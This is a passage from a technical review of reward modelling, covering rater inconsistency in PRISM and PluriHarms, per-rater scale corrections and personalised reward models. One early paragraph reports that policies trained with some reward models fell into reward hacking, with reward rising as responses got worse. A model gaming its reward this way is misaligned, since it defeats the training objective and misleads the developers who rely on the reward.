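| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
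| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 87.6 |

The first two columns repeat the comparison between keeping votes and combining them, since both are Bradley–Terry models. Vote shares were more accurate in four rows and majority labels in two, so again neither was clearly more accurate. But the model trained on majority labels gave worse probabilities in five of the six rows, as measured by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. For MultiPref at 8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on vote shares. This fits the earlier finding that majority labels inflate scores.

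Overconfidence may also matter in reinforcement learning. When these reward models (3 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref) were used to train a small language model, those trained on majority labels and those trained on mean and variance without thresholds soon led to reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. The experiments list only one penalty weight, β. If the scores weren't rescaled, inflated scores would have weakened the penalty relative to the reward, which alone could explain part of the failure of majority labels.

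If we count only the Skywork version, the threshold models have the best result in five of the six rows, and the gains are large for MultiPref. But the gains may not come from fixing the scale, because the threshold labels also add outside information about which responses are good. The Skywork reward model that supplied one set of these labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, higher than every model in the table. None of the competing models received the same extra labels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing the scale from the benefit of learning from a better reward model.

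The pattern of gains fits the second explanation at least as well. The gains are largest for MultiPref, where the other models are weakest, and nearly vanish for HelpSteer2 at 8 billion parameters, where the ordinary mean-and-variance model already scores 88.2%. Copying can't fully explain the gains, because the larger models with DeepSeek Flash thresholds beat DeepSeek Flash's own score of 81.7%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, no threshold model beat the best model without thresholds by more than 1.5 points in any of these six settings.

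### Does the predicted variance measure preference or error?

A distributional reward model that learns from one rating per person can predict how much raters disagree, which the mean rating hides, but it can't distinguish rater error from stable personal preference. For both pools of raters in the section on reliability, a perfect distributional model would predict a variance of 3, although all of that variance is error in pool A and four-fifths of it is stable personal preference in pool B.

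In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the corresponding result for votes. If anonymous raters must choose one of two responses, an even split could come from everyone choosing at random, from two opposing camps that each vote consistently, or from a population that has no preference and was forced to pick. No statistical test on such votes can distinguish these cases, however many votes there are.

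Repeated votes by the same people can. Saravanan and colleagues score a vote as +1 or −1 and let τ be the variance, between people, of each person's average vote on a pair. Then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If 70% of the votes on a pair go to the long response, two random votes from different people disagree 42% of the time. This could happen because 70% of people always prefer the long response and 30% always prefer the short one. In that case, nobody contradicts themselves, and all of the 42% is lasting disagreement. It could also happen because everyone prefers the long response but votes for the short one by mistake 30% of the time. Two votes from the same person then also disagree 42% of the time, and τ is zero.

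The threshold method has the same problem, because its proof establishes only the size of the spread, not what it consists of. The problem is worse in practice, because the proof requires each label to reflect the opinion of a random member of the population, but in the experiments a single machine judge grades each response once. The model can then learn only how hard that judge's grade is to predict from the text. The judge's grades are also biased. Jha finds that three open-weight judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts.

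Another result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* suggests that the variance its model predicts is at least partly error. When the model chose the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the mean led to choices that scored higher on a separate reward model, which gives each response a single number. With only one scorer, there was no disagreement between scorers to avoid, so the penalty presumably helped by steering the choice away from responses whose predicted means were unreliable or too high.

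The WildBench prompts suggest that some of the predicted variance reflects real differences in preference. People hold settled views on whether to comply with a questionable request, and the five-category model ranked many such prompts near the top even though it wasn't trained to identify them. So predicted variance probably contains both preference and error, in proportions that nobody has measured and that may differ between kinds of prompts.

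Neither dataset can be used to measure the proportions directly, because no annotator judged the same pair twice. But MultiPref records who made each judgment. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) divides the data into an earlier and a later part, and 80 annotators have at least 50 judgments in the earlier part and 10 in the later one. That is enough to start testing whether people who chose the shorter response on some pairs also choose it on others.

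## PRISM and PluriHarms: raters who contradict themselves

If someone gives the same answer 10 points on one occasion and 100 on another, at least one of those scores doesn't reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and argue from their findings that ratings often don't reflect preferences at all.

### Two datasets of slider ratings

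*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants chose what to talk about, but had to devote some conversations to their values or to controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions.

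For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model had written eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final selection favours the middle of that range, where people disagree most. Li and colleagues excluded eight other people who failed an attention check. The remaining 100 rated a few plainly harmful test prompts 92 on average and plainly harmless ones 7, so they were paying attention at least to the easy items.

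Neither dataset has a planned retest like those in the studies of faces and paintings, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs whose lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt occurs twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

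These rates don't necessarily mean the ratings are poor. If each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, almost a fifth of exact repeats would differ by at least 15 points. But retest consistency would still be about 0.9 if a person's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points.

An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, and doesn't explain why it differs from the 20%. PRISM's opening screens alone contain roughly 42,000 pairs of ratings that one person gave to different replies to the same prompt. If the 43,933 pairs include these, the 55% mostly shows that people like some replies more than others.

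The smaller count has the same problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In 70 of the other 71, a rater used the slider as intended, giving different scores to different answers to the same prompt.

### The 44 identical repeats

The best evidence from PRISM is 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, response and model were the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One person wrote "Hello" to a model and scored its reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.

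Ghafouri and colleagues sort these cases into four types.

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many had no opinion to report.
- A **constructed preference** is an opinion that someone forms on the spot, from whatever stands out at that moment. One person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.
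- A **measurement artifact** comes from the rating process. One model simply repeated the user's message, and the same person scored this failure at 47 and 1, perhaps because they hadn't read it properly the first time.
- A **genuine preference** reflects what the rater values, though the rater may still be unsure. The only example among the 44 is a person who gave 63 and 85 to a model that agreed with a political statement.

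| Content of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 pairs because their scores were at least 15 points apart, so the percentages don't describe identical repeats in general, let alone all ratings. If the 44 came from 400 identical repeats, for example, non-attitudes would make up 6% of the repeats instead of 57%. The true share could be higher than such a calculation suggests, because a person with no opinion about greetings might give every greeting an 80 and look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge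 that their design can't show how common each type is.

The table also depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reasonable preference that would explain the scores, so it is unsurprising that all the greetings are in that column.

Some of the contradictions may have simpler causes. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's scores cluster at exactly 50 because participants sometimes left the slider where it started. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of 50. Some identical answers may also have appeared side by side, since participants saw two answers from the same model in later turns. The matching also ignored the earlier conversation, so a polite closing remark could have followed good advice in one case and bad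 advice in the other.

Averaging rightly reduces the rating error caused by untouched sliders and by raters who have no opinion. A developer can also address untouched sliders by requiring raters to move them, but that won't help when raters have no opinion about a greeting.

### Planned repeats

A few studies have deliberately asked people to judge the same responses again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose the answer they would rather receive and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each choice had a 20% chance of differing from the person's usual one. When people first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

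In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. This fits the idea that people form such preferences as they choose, although someone who misses a swap might still repeat their original choice if asked again.

Other judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but lasting differences in how people judge similarity probably explain some of that disagreement.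 Similarly, Chew and colleagues found in a case study that stable tendencies of individual annotators accounted for much of the disagreement over labels.

### Similar prompts are not always equivalent

The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent, but thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while the other asks which personal details it keeps about its pupils.

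For those four pairs, a large difference in scores can be a sign of careful reading. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases (44%), people gave a score more than 15 points higher to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues considered worse. Li and colleagues also wanted prompts with similar wording but different degrees of harm, so they had a model write eleven versions of each one.

The stricter count is more convincing. On the three equivalent pairs, 47 of 281 cases (17%) differed by more than 30 points. On the other four pairs, 31 of 392 (8%) differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Together these make up 12% of all cases, which is a third of the original rate.

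In one of the equivalent pairs, both prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0, but the average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power, so many raters may have found the first more worrying. If most raters share that difference, it isn't individual carelessness, and averaging will preserve it.

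Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software provide a cleaner test. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, as we would expect from rating error.

### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency shifts harm ratings in one direction. For this they use a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. They sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculate for each rater and theme

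$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of the rater's scores, drawn at random}}$$

Raters' ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm ratings. The half of raters with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. Removing either half would move the overall mean by only about half that amount, but the paper's abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

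The limits of the scale may explain part of the link. Scores that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, while scores that average 90 can have one of at most 30. Dividing by the rater's own variance only partly corrects for this.

Suppose a lenient rater scores three prompts on a mild theme at 10, 30 and 50, and three prompts on each of two serious themes at 50, 70 and 90. A strict rater gives each prompt 30 points more, capped at 100. The lenient rater's average ratio is 0.57 and the strict rater's is 0.50, so the strict rater looks more consistent, although neither contradicts themselves. The difference would almost vanish with equal numbers of mild and serious themes, so the size of this effect in PluriHarms is hard to guess.

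More fundamentally, the ratio compares a person's scores for different prompts on the same theme, which range from fairly harmless to dangerous, so it doesn't measure self-contradiction. A rater who carefully separates a worried parent's question from a predator's gets a higher ratio than one who scores nearly everything about child safety close to 100. Filtering by this ratio could favor one view of harm over another, by removing people who judge each request on its details and keeping those who treat whole subjects as off limits.

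Other results suggest that PluriHarms raters do have lasting views, or at least lasting habits. Li and colleagues gave 100 of one person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was 19 points, compared with 25 when they gave it everyone's mean ratings instead. Part of the gain must come from learning how high the person generally scores, but if someone answered at random, GPT-4.1 could do no better than guess their average every time.

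Raters' backgrounds explain little of their disagreement. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But such traits accounted for only 2% of the variance on their own and 7% with their interactions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits did not usefully predict the inconsistency ratio either, and conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent raters by demographic group. Those raters may still have a viewpoint, since lasting tastes can be unrelated to demographics, as the liking for abstract art was.

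### The 18.6% of labels that flipped

To test how inconsistent raters affect majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts.

In the appendix, removing the less consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 labels compared with using all raters. That is 11%, lower than the headline figure. Removing the more consistent half instead changed 11 labels. Together, the 28 changes equal about 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure seems to combine the two experiments.

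Some of those labels would presumably have flipped even if the filter had removed a random half of the raters, because PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a comparison with random removal. It is also impossible to tell from a flip alone which label is right. If the removed raters were careless, the new label is probably better, but if they were consistently more permissive, the filter has removed a minority view or even a majority one.

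### Replies to the main objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their raters were not simply inattentive, because the inconsistencies persist among those who passed the attention checks and vary with wording and subject matter. This makes widespread random clicking unlikely. But PluriHarms had three attention checks among more than 150 items, and these could easily have missed occasional lapses.

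Another objection is that a better statistical model could account for the noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They answer that such a model would treat all four types as degrees of one problem, even though a rating given without an opinion should be excluded, a confusing question rewritten, and a real disagreement preserved. They add that ordinary noise models do not assume that errors favour lower harm ratings. The first reply is strong, but the second relies on the inconsistency ratio, which may measure something else.

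According to the study, nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other preference datasets, or whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. The study did not train a reward model, so its evidence concerns ratings and majority labels.

### When a rater consistently means something else

Retests can't detect a rater who understands the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a user describes a painful breakup and a model replies with an accurate list of legal steps. The rater who wants information gives it a 5, and the rater who wants emotional support gives it a 2. Each rater would give the same score again a week later, with the responses in a different order, or on a similar question.

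The two raters might want the same things from a chatbot and differ only in what they call helpful, but the division of a rating used so far counts the difference between their ratings as stable personal preference. Ghafouri and colleagues call this kind of difference in interpretation measurement non-invariance, and recommend revising the question instead of building a personalised model for each rater. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, or checking statistically whether groups that otherwise give similar ratings differ on particular items.

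People can agree on a principle and still interpret it differently. In PRISM's opening survey, most people agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, but the survey could not show whether they meant the same thing by those words. PluriHarms ratings are also open to interpretation, because one rater may score how likely a harm is and another how bad it would be.

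A developer who wants people's overall reactions may want to keep some of this variation. But if the developer wanted raters to judge how informative a response is, a rater who scores emotional support instead is answering the wrong question, even if they do so consistently. Retest consistency therefore gives only an upper limit on how much disagreement comes from preference.

### When many raters change together

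The discussion so far has treated each rater's errors as independent of other raters' errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could shift many raters in the same direction. People who label for long hours or spend the day reading violent material may start to prefer different answers. Contractors may also move between content moderation and preference work and bring the strain with them.

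Let s be a rater's state, such as rested or exhausted. The preference that a reward model learns from is an average over the states in which people happened to work:

$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[p_s(A \succ B)\right]$$

Suppose rested raters prefer a thorough answer to a short one 60% of the time, but tired raters do so only 40% of the time. If tired raters supply 70% of the labels, the thorough answer gets 46% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score the short one higher. Hiring more people to work the same shifts would only make the estimate of 46% more precise. The bias remains even if raters tire independently of one another, as long as tired raters are common and tiredness shifts their choices in the same direction.

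Raters' errors can also be correlated, for example when a whole team works to the same deadline. If the errors of any two raters correlate at 0.2, averaging 100 raters reduces the error variance only to 21% of one rater's, about as much as averaging five independent raters would. Checks on agreement may not reveal the problem, as with any shared bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they have not measured the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

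There is some evidence that labelling deteriorates during a project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In later batches, agreement fell and confusion increased between all the labels. At least one annotator also gave longer runs of the same label, a sign of inattention. Confusion between "negative" and "neutral" was the most common kind in every batch, and the paper attributes it to how indirectly Setswana speakers express criticism. Fatigue late in the project therefore probably added error to disagreement that the text had caused from the start. But the fall in agreement suggests that annotators became careless independently, rather than shifting together as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

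A retest could misclassify a shift that raters share, just as it can misclassify a passing mood. The shift looks like a stable preference if raters are exhausted in both sessions, and like rating error if they are exhausted in only one. To separate a rater's temporary state from their preferences, researchers need to have people judge the same responses under different conditions, and record how long each person had been working and what they had seen before. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they rarely include these repeated judgments or records.

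## Reward models fitted to each rater

Few preference datasets contain repeated judgments, but many record who made each one. Researchers can use these records to apply the test that Higashi used for faces and artworks, which checks whether a person's earlier choices predict their later ones better than everyone else's choices do. Random error can't improve these predictions, because a mistake on one response doesn't help predict the next one.

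A reward model fitted to one rater can predict that rater's scores better just by learning how lenient they are. Someone who has given high scores so far will probably keep giving them, whatever their preferences. Researchers therefore have to separate a rater's preferences from their use of the scale before counting better predictions as evidence of taste.

### When leniency passes for quality

Suppose raters agree completely about quality and differ only in how they use the scale. Rater i's score for response j is then

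$$y_{ij} = \beta_i + \alpha_i q_j, \qquad \alpha_i > 0$$

The offset β sets how high the rater's scores are, and the slope α sets how far apart they are. For two responses A and B,

$$y_{iA} - y_{iB} = \alpha_i\,(q_A - q_B)$$

The offset cancels in the difference between the two scores, and a positive slope can't change the sign of that difference. Every rater therefore puts the two responses in the same order, however strict or lenient they are and however much of the scale they use.

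Raw scores can rank responses wrongly when different people score different responses. Suppose response A has a quality of 70 and response B has a quality of 60. A strict rater takes off 20 points and a lenient one adds 10. If the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, A gets 50 and B gets 70. A reward model trained on these scores learns that B is better by 20 points, although both raters would have put A ahead by 10.

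Assigning many raters at random to each response reduces the error caused by differences in leniency, and having one person compare both responses removes it. In PRISM, each participant scores answers in their own conversations, so these differences don't affect comparisons within a conversation, but they can distort comparisons between different participants' conversations. If lenient people tend to ask about lighter subjects, a model trained on the raw scores can learn to score answers on those subjects higher.

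Raters' slopes, meaning how much their scores change with the strength of their preference, cause a different problem when raters disagree. If two people prefer A by 5 points each and a third prefers B by 20, B has the higher mean score. The third person may care more or may use more of the slider, and we can't tell which from the scores.

### PEBS: a correction for each rater

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, estimates these offsets and slopes for real raters.

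1. Train one reward model on everybody's choices. Raj fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRISM. For people outside the training data, it picked the preferred response 64% of the time.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the model's score into that rater's own score. This gives a slope and an offset.
3. Estimate how much raters really differ. The fitted slopes vary partly because each one rests on few ratings, so subtract the variance expected from that cause. What remains is τ². Do the same for the offsets.
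4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the average, keeping only a fraction ω of the difference:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

Here V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. For offsets on PRISM, Raj estimates a τ² of about 116 and a residual standard deviation of 23.5 points, so V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. Suppose a rater's scores average 20 points more than the common line predicts. After five ratings, ω is 0.51 and the method adds about 10 points to its predictions for that rater. After twenty ratings, it adds about 16.

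Raj tested the corrections on held-out ratings from 1,394 participants.

| Prediction of a person's scores | Typical error (points out of 100) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines, moved towards the average | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting for raters' leniency. Correcting only the offsets lowers the error by 7.5%, and correcting only the slopes lowers it by 0.7%. The offset correction helps even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores so that they carry no information about the responses.

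Some of the gain doesn't last beyond a conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the gain fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. A participant's mood or chosen subject may have raised or lowered all the scores in a conversation.

The corrections also don't change the order of responses, which follows from the algebra. With or without them, the model picked the higher-scored response in 68.34% of pairs. A chatbot that picked the top-scoring response would give practically all 1,394 people the same answer after the correction as before it, although Raj presents scale use as a further kind of human diversity that developers should respect.

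One further experiment appears to contradict this. Raj relabelled PRISM's preference pairs with the corrected scores, trained new language models on them, and reports gains of 9 and 13 percentage points in predicting new people's choices. These gains are poor evidence for the correction itself if both responses in a pair receive the same rater's correction, because the corrected and uncorrected scores then give the pair the same label. Relabelling with the plain reward model should then have worked equally well.

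PEBS lowers the error on PluriHarms by 9.7%, but as with the safety ratings of streets, a rater's offset may reflect an opinion and not just a scoring habit. Someone who gives every prompt a low harm score may think that an assistant should answer more of them.

Raj also tested whether demographic traits could replace the individual corrections. Of age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, only gender was significantly related to the offsets after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of their variance. None of the traits was significantly related to the slopes. Noise in the fitted offsets lowers that percentage, but with at least six ratings per person the true figure is unlikely to be much above 3%. So to correct for a rater's leniency, a developer needs ratings from that person, not just their age or country.

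### Reward features

To capture taste, a model must be able to rank two responses differently for different people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a simple way to do this. The reward model outputs several numbers for each response, called features, and each person has a weight for every feature:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

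Here φ_k is the k-th feature and w_hk is the weight, possibly negative, that person h gives it. The rewards then go into the Bradley–Terry model as usual.

Suppose the two features are length and warmth, and response A scores 2 points higher than B on length but 1 point lower on warmth. For a person with weights of 1 and 1, the reward difference is 2 − 1 = 1, and they pick A 73% of the time. For a person with weights of −1 and 1, the difference is −2 − 1 = −3, and they pick A 5% of the time. The average of their weights is 0 and 1, which gives a difference of −1, so a model with the average weights gives B the higher reward for both people.

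Training needs comparisons labelled with a rater identifier. The model learns the features and all the raters' weights together, and raters don't have to describe what they care about. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights by ordinary logistic regression, with one unknown per feature.

Barreto and colleagues simulated the raters in their main experiments. They wrote 13 formulas for properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and each simulated rater liked or disliked each property. They trained on 60 raters and tested on 500 new ones, using UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses. The reward-feature model learned 32 features without access to the 13 formulas.

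| Model | Comparisons from the new rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | none | 62.6% |
| Pooled model, last layer refitted | 10 | 62.9% |
| Reward features | 1 | 54.8% |
| Reward features | 5 | 58.9% |
| Reward features | 10 | 70.5% |
| Reward features | 30 | 76.6% |
| Reward features | 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the personal model did worse than the pooled one. With ten, it did clearly better. However, these simulated raters never made a mistake, so real people would probably have to supply more than ten comparisons.

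Refitting the pooled model's last layer for each rater gained almost nothing. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture what raters differ about. If so, pooling during training loses information that later personalisation can't easily restore. But the refit may have failed partly because that layer has 1,024 weights per person, far too many to learn from ten comparisons.

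Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as raters, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most of these tests. But the experiments kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, and each rater had learned from the preferences of a group of people rather than one person.

### Tests on real people

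Two other groups proposed almost the same architecture in 2025, and both used PRISM. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needed several people's judgments of the same prompt, which PRISM doesn't provide, so it added judgments from language models simulating users. Its results on that dataset are therefore weak evidence about PRISM's participants.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported better predictions of individual preferences on several datasets. A later replication attempt got lower accuracies, and correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that a bug in the released preprocessing had affected the published figures.

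That attempt is part of the most careful test on real raters so far. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Setting δ, the personal part of each rater's reward model, to zero leaves a pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures what the personal part contributes. This comparison was run on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The Community Alignment sample was 200 people who had each supplied a median of 225 comparisons.

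On Community Alignment, the fitted model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the ready-made reward model it started from. The shared part accounted for all of this gain, and removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The deviations did not help even without the penalty that keeps them small, or for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For new people with five comparisons each, adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With more comparisons, this loss disappeared, but the deviation still did not improve accuracy.

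Eldagla and colleagues also scored each person's held-out choices with weights fitted to somebody else. If people have lasting tastes that the model can learn, their own weights should do better. Their own weights did better by 40 percentage points for artificial users with built-in tastes, but the difference was about zero for the real people in both datasets.

Other recent models show gains on real people. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a personalised reward model on users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier comparison per person, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Accuracy should not rise like this if the earlier choices were nothing but error. Still, the 13-point gain between one comparison and three is suspiciously steep, since the same increase raised accuracy by less than 3 points for Barreto and colleagues'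 simulated raters, who made no errors. The earlier comparisons may also have given the model information about the subjects these users ask about. On PRISM, *P-GenRM* reaches 65% to 68%, much the same as Raj's pooled model, though the test sets differ.

*PerSPL* (2026) supplements each person's short history with a pool of unlabelled responses. It reports the highest average accuracy among eight methods on Chatbot Arena and Reddit TLDR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The evidence from real people is mixed, and the strictest comparison found no benefit from fitting a model to each rater.

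### What a null result can show

A model may find no personal preferences because it has too little data, so this result doesn't establish that the raters' disagreement was error. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether PRISM had enough data by adding an artificial preference to its responses, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per person. PRISM therefore contains enough data to detect a strong preference of that form, though weaker ones could still be missed.

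Their checks can't settle whether the model's features capture the ways real raters differ. The model used fixed features from a Skywork reward model, which had been trained to produce a single score for everybody. Both artificial tests defined preferences in terms of those same features, so the model was certain to be able to represent them. Real people may differ about things the features barely record. Barreto and colleagues' refitted pooled model also showed almost no personal preferences, even though the raters in that experiment differed by design.

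Tastes can also be too specific to generalize, as may have happened with the artworks. For example, someone's reliable preference for one answer about their home town may not help predict their other choices.

The null result makes large, general differences between raters, such as a consistent liking for long answers, less likely in these two datasets, provided that the Skywork features capture them. It doesn't measure how much stable preference is lost to averaging. A null result would be more informative if the features had been learned from comparisons with rater identifiers and the same people had judged some pairs twice. If they repeated their choices and the result was still null, the preferences would be real but hard to learn.

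A positive result may not reflect a rater's preferences, because a rater who always favours the answer on the left, or who consistently misreads "helpful", is also predictable.

### The benchmark behind the 75.9% figure

Raj cites *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a single reward model serves individuals badly. Leading reward models reach at most 75.9% accuracy on this benchmark. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one response that follows the list and another that deliberately avoids it. A reward model is right if it scores the first response higher.

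Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with 75.9% on questions about lifestyle, 75.5% on society and 72.4% on the arts. The judges received no information about the user in these tests, so these scores measure how often general good sense happens to match one person's wishes. When Gemini also received the user's list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%.

The gap of more than 20 points shows how much it can help to know what someone wants, but it exaggerates what a typical user loses, because ordinary candidate responses aren't written to ignore a particular person's wishes. The preferred responses were also slightly better in general quality. Human annotators rated them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6.

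The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a person's earlier choices predict later ones. Ma and colleagues did give reward models the user's earlier questions, but adding them directly made general-purpose reward models less accurate. When a separate model first used those questions to guess the user's list, accuracy recovered and often passed the original level.

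### How many ratings a person must supply

There is a strong case for pooling when each person has given few ratings. A pooled model ignores individual taste, which adds error equal to the variance of stable personal preference, σ_p². A personal model replaces that error with estimation error, because its estimates of a person's taste pick up the error in their ratings.

The trade-off is easy to calculate if a person's taste depends on d known features that follow a normal distribution, and ordinary least squares estimates the weights from n ratings. The expected cost of estimation is dσ_e²/(n − d − 1), so the personal model has the lower error only if

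$$n > d + 1 + d\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_p^2}$$

The careful raters in pool B, from the section on reliability, have different tastes, with an error variance of 0.6 and a preference variance of 2.4. With eight features, a personal model becomes worthwhile for them after 11 ratings. If the two variances were swapped, it would take more than 41. In pool A, where nobody has a personal taste, a personal model would never be worthwhile.

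Shrinkage lowers these thresholds because it moves uncertain estimates back towards the pooled model. With PEBS, which learns only two numbers per person, the corrections beat a common line from five ratings onward, compared with 20 without shrinkage. Even the shrunken version did worse than the common line at around three ratings, so Raj advises using the common line until a person has given five. Shrinkage does the most harm to people with unusual habits and few ratings, because it treats them as nearly average.

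A comparison carries less information than a rating on a fine scale, so learning a person's taste usually takes more comparisons than ratings. Public datasets rarely include both many people and a long history for each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a method for adapting to new users, used PRISM data from 1,287 people, with an average of six conversations each. It also used Reddit TLDR data with about 3,750 comparisons per person, but from only 40 people.

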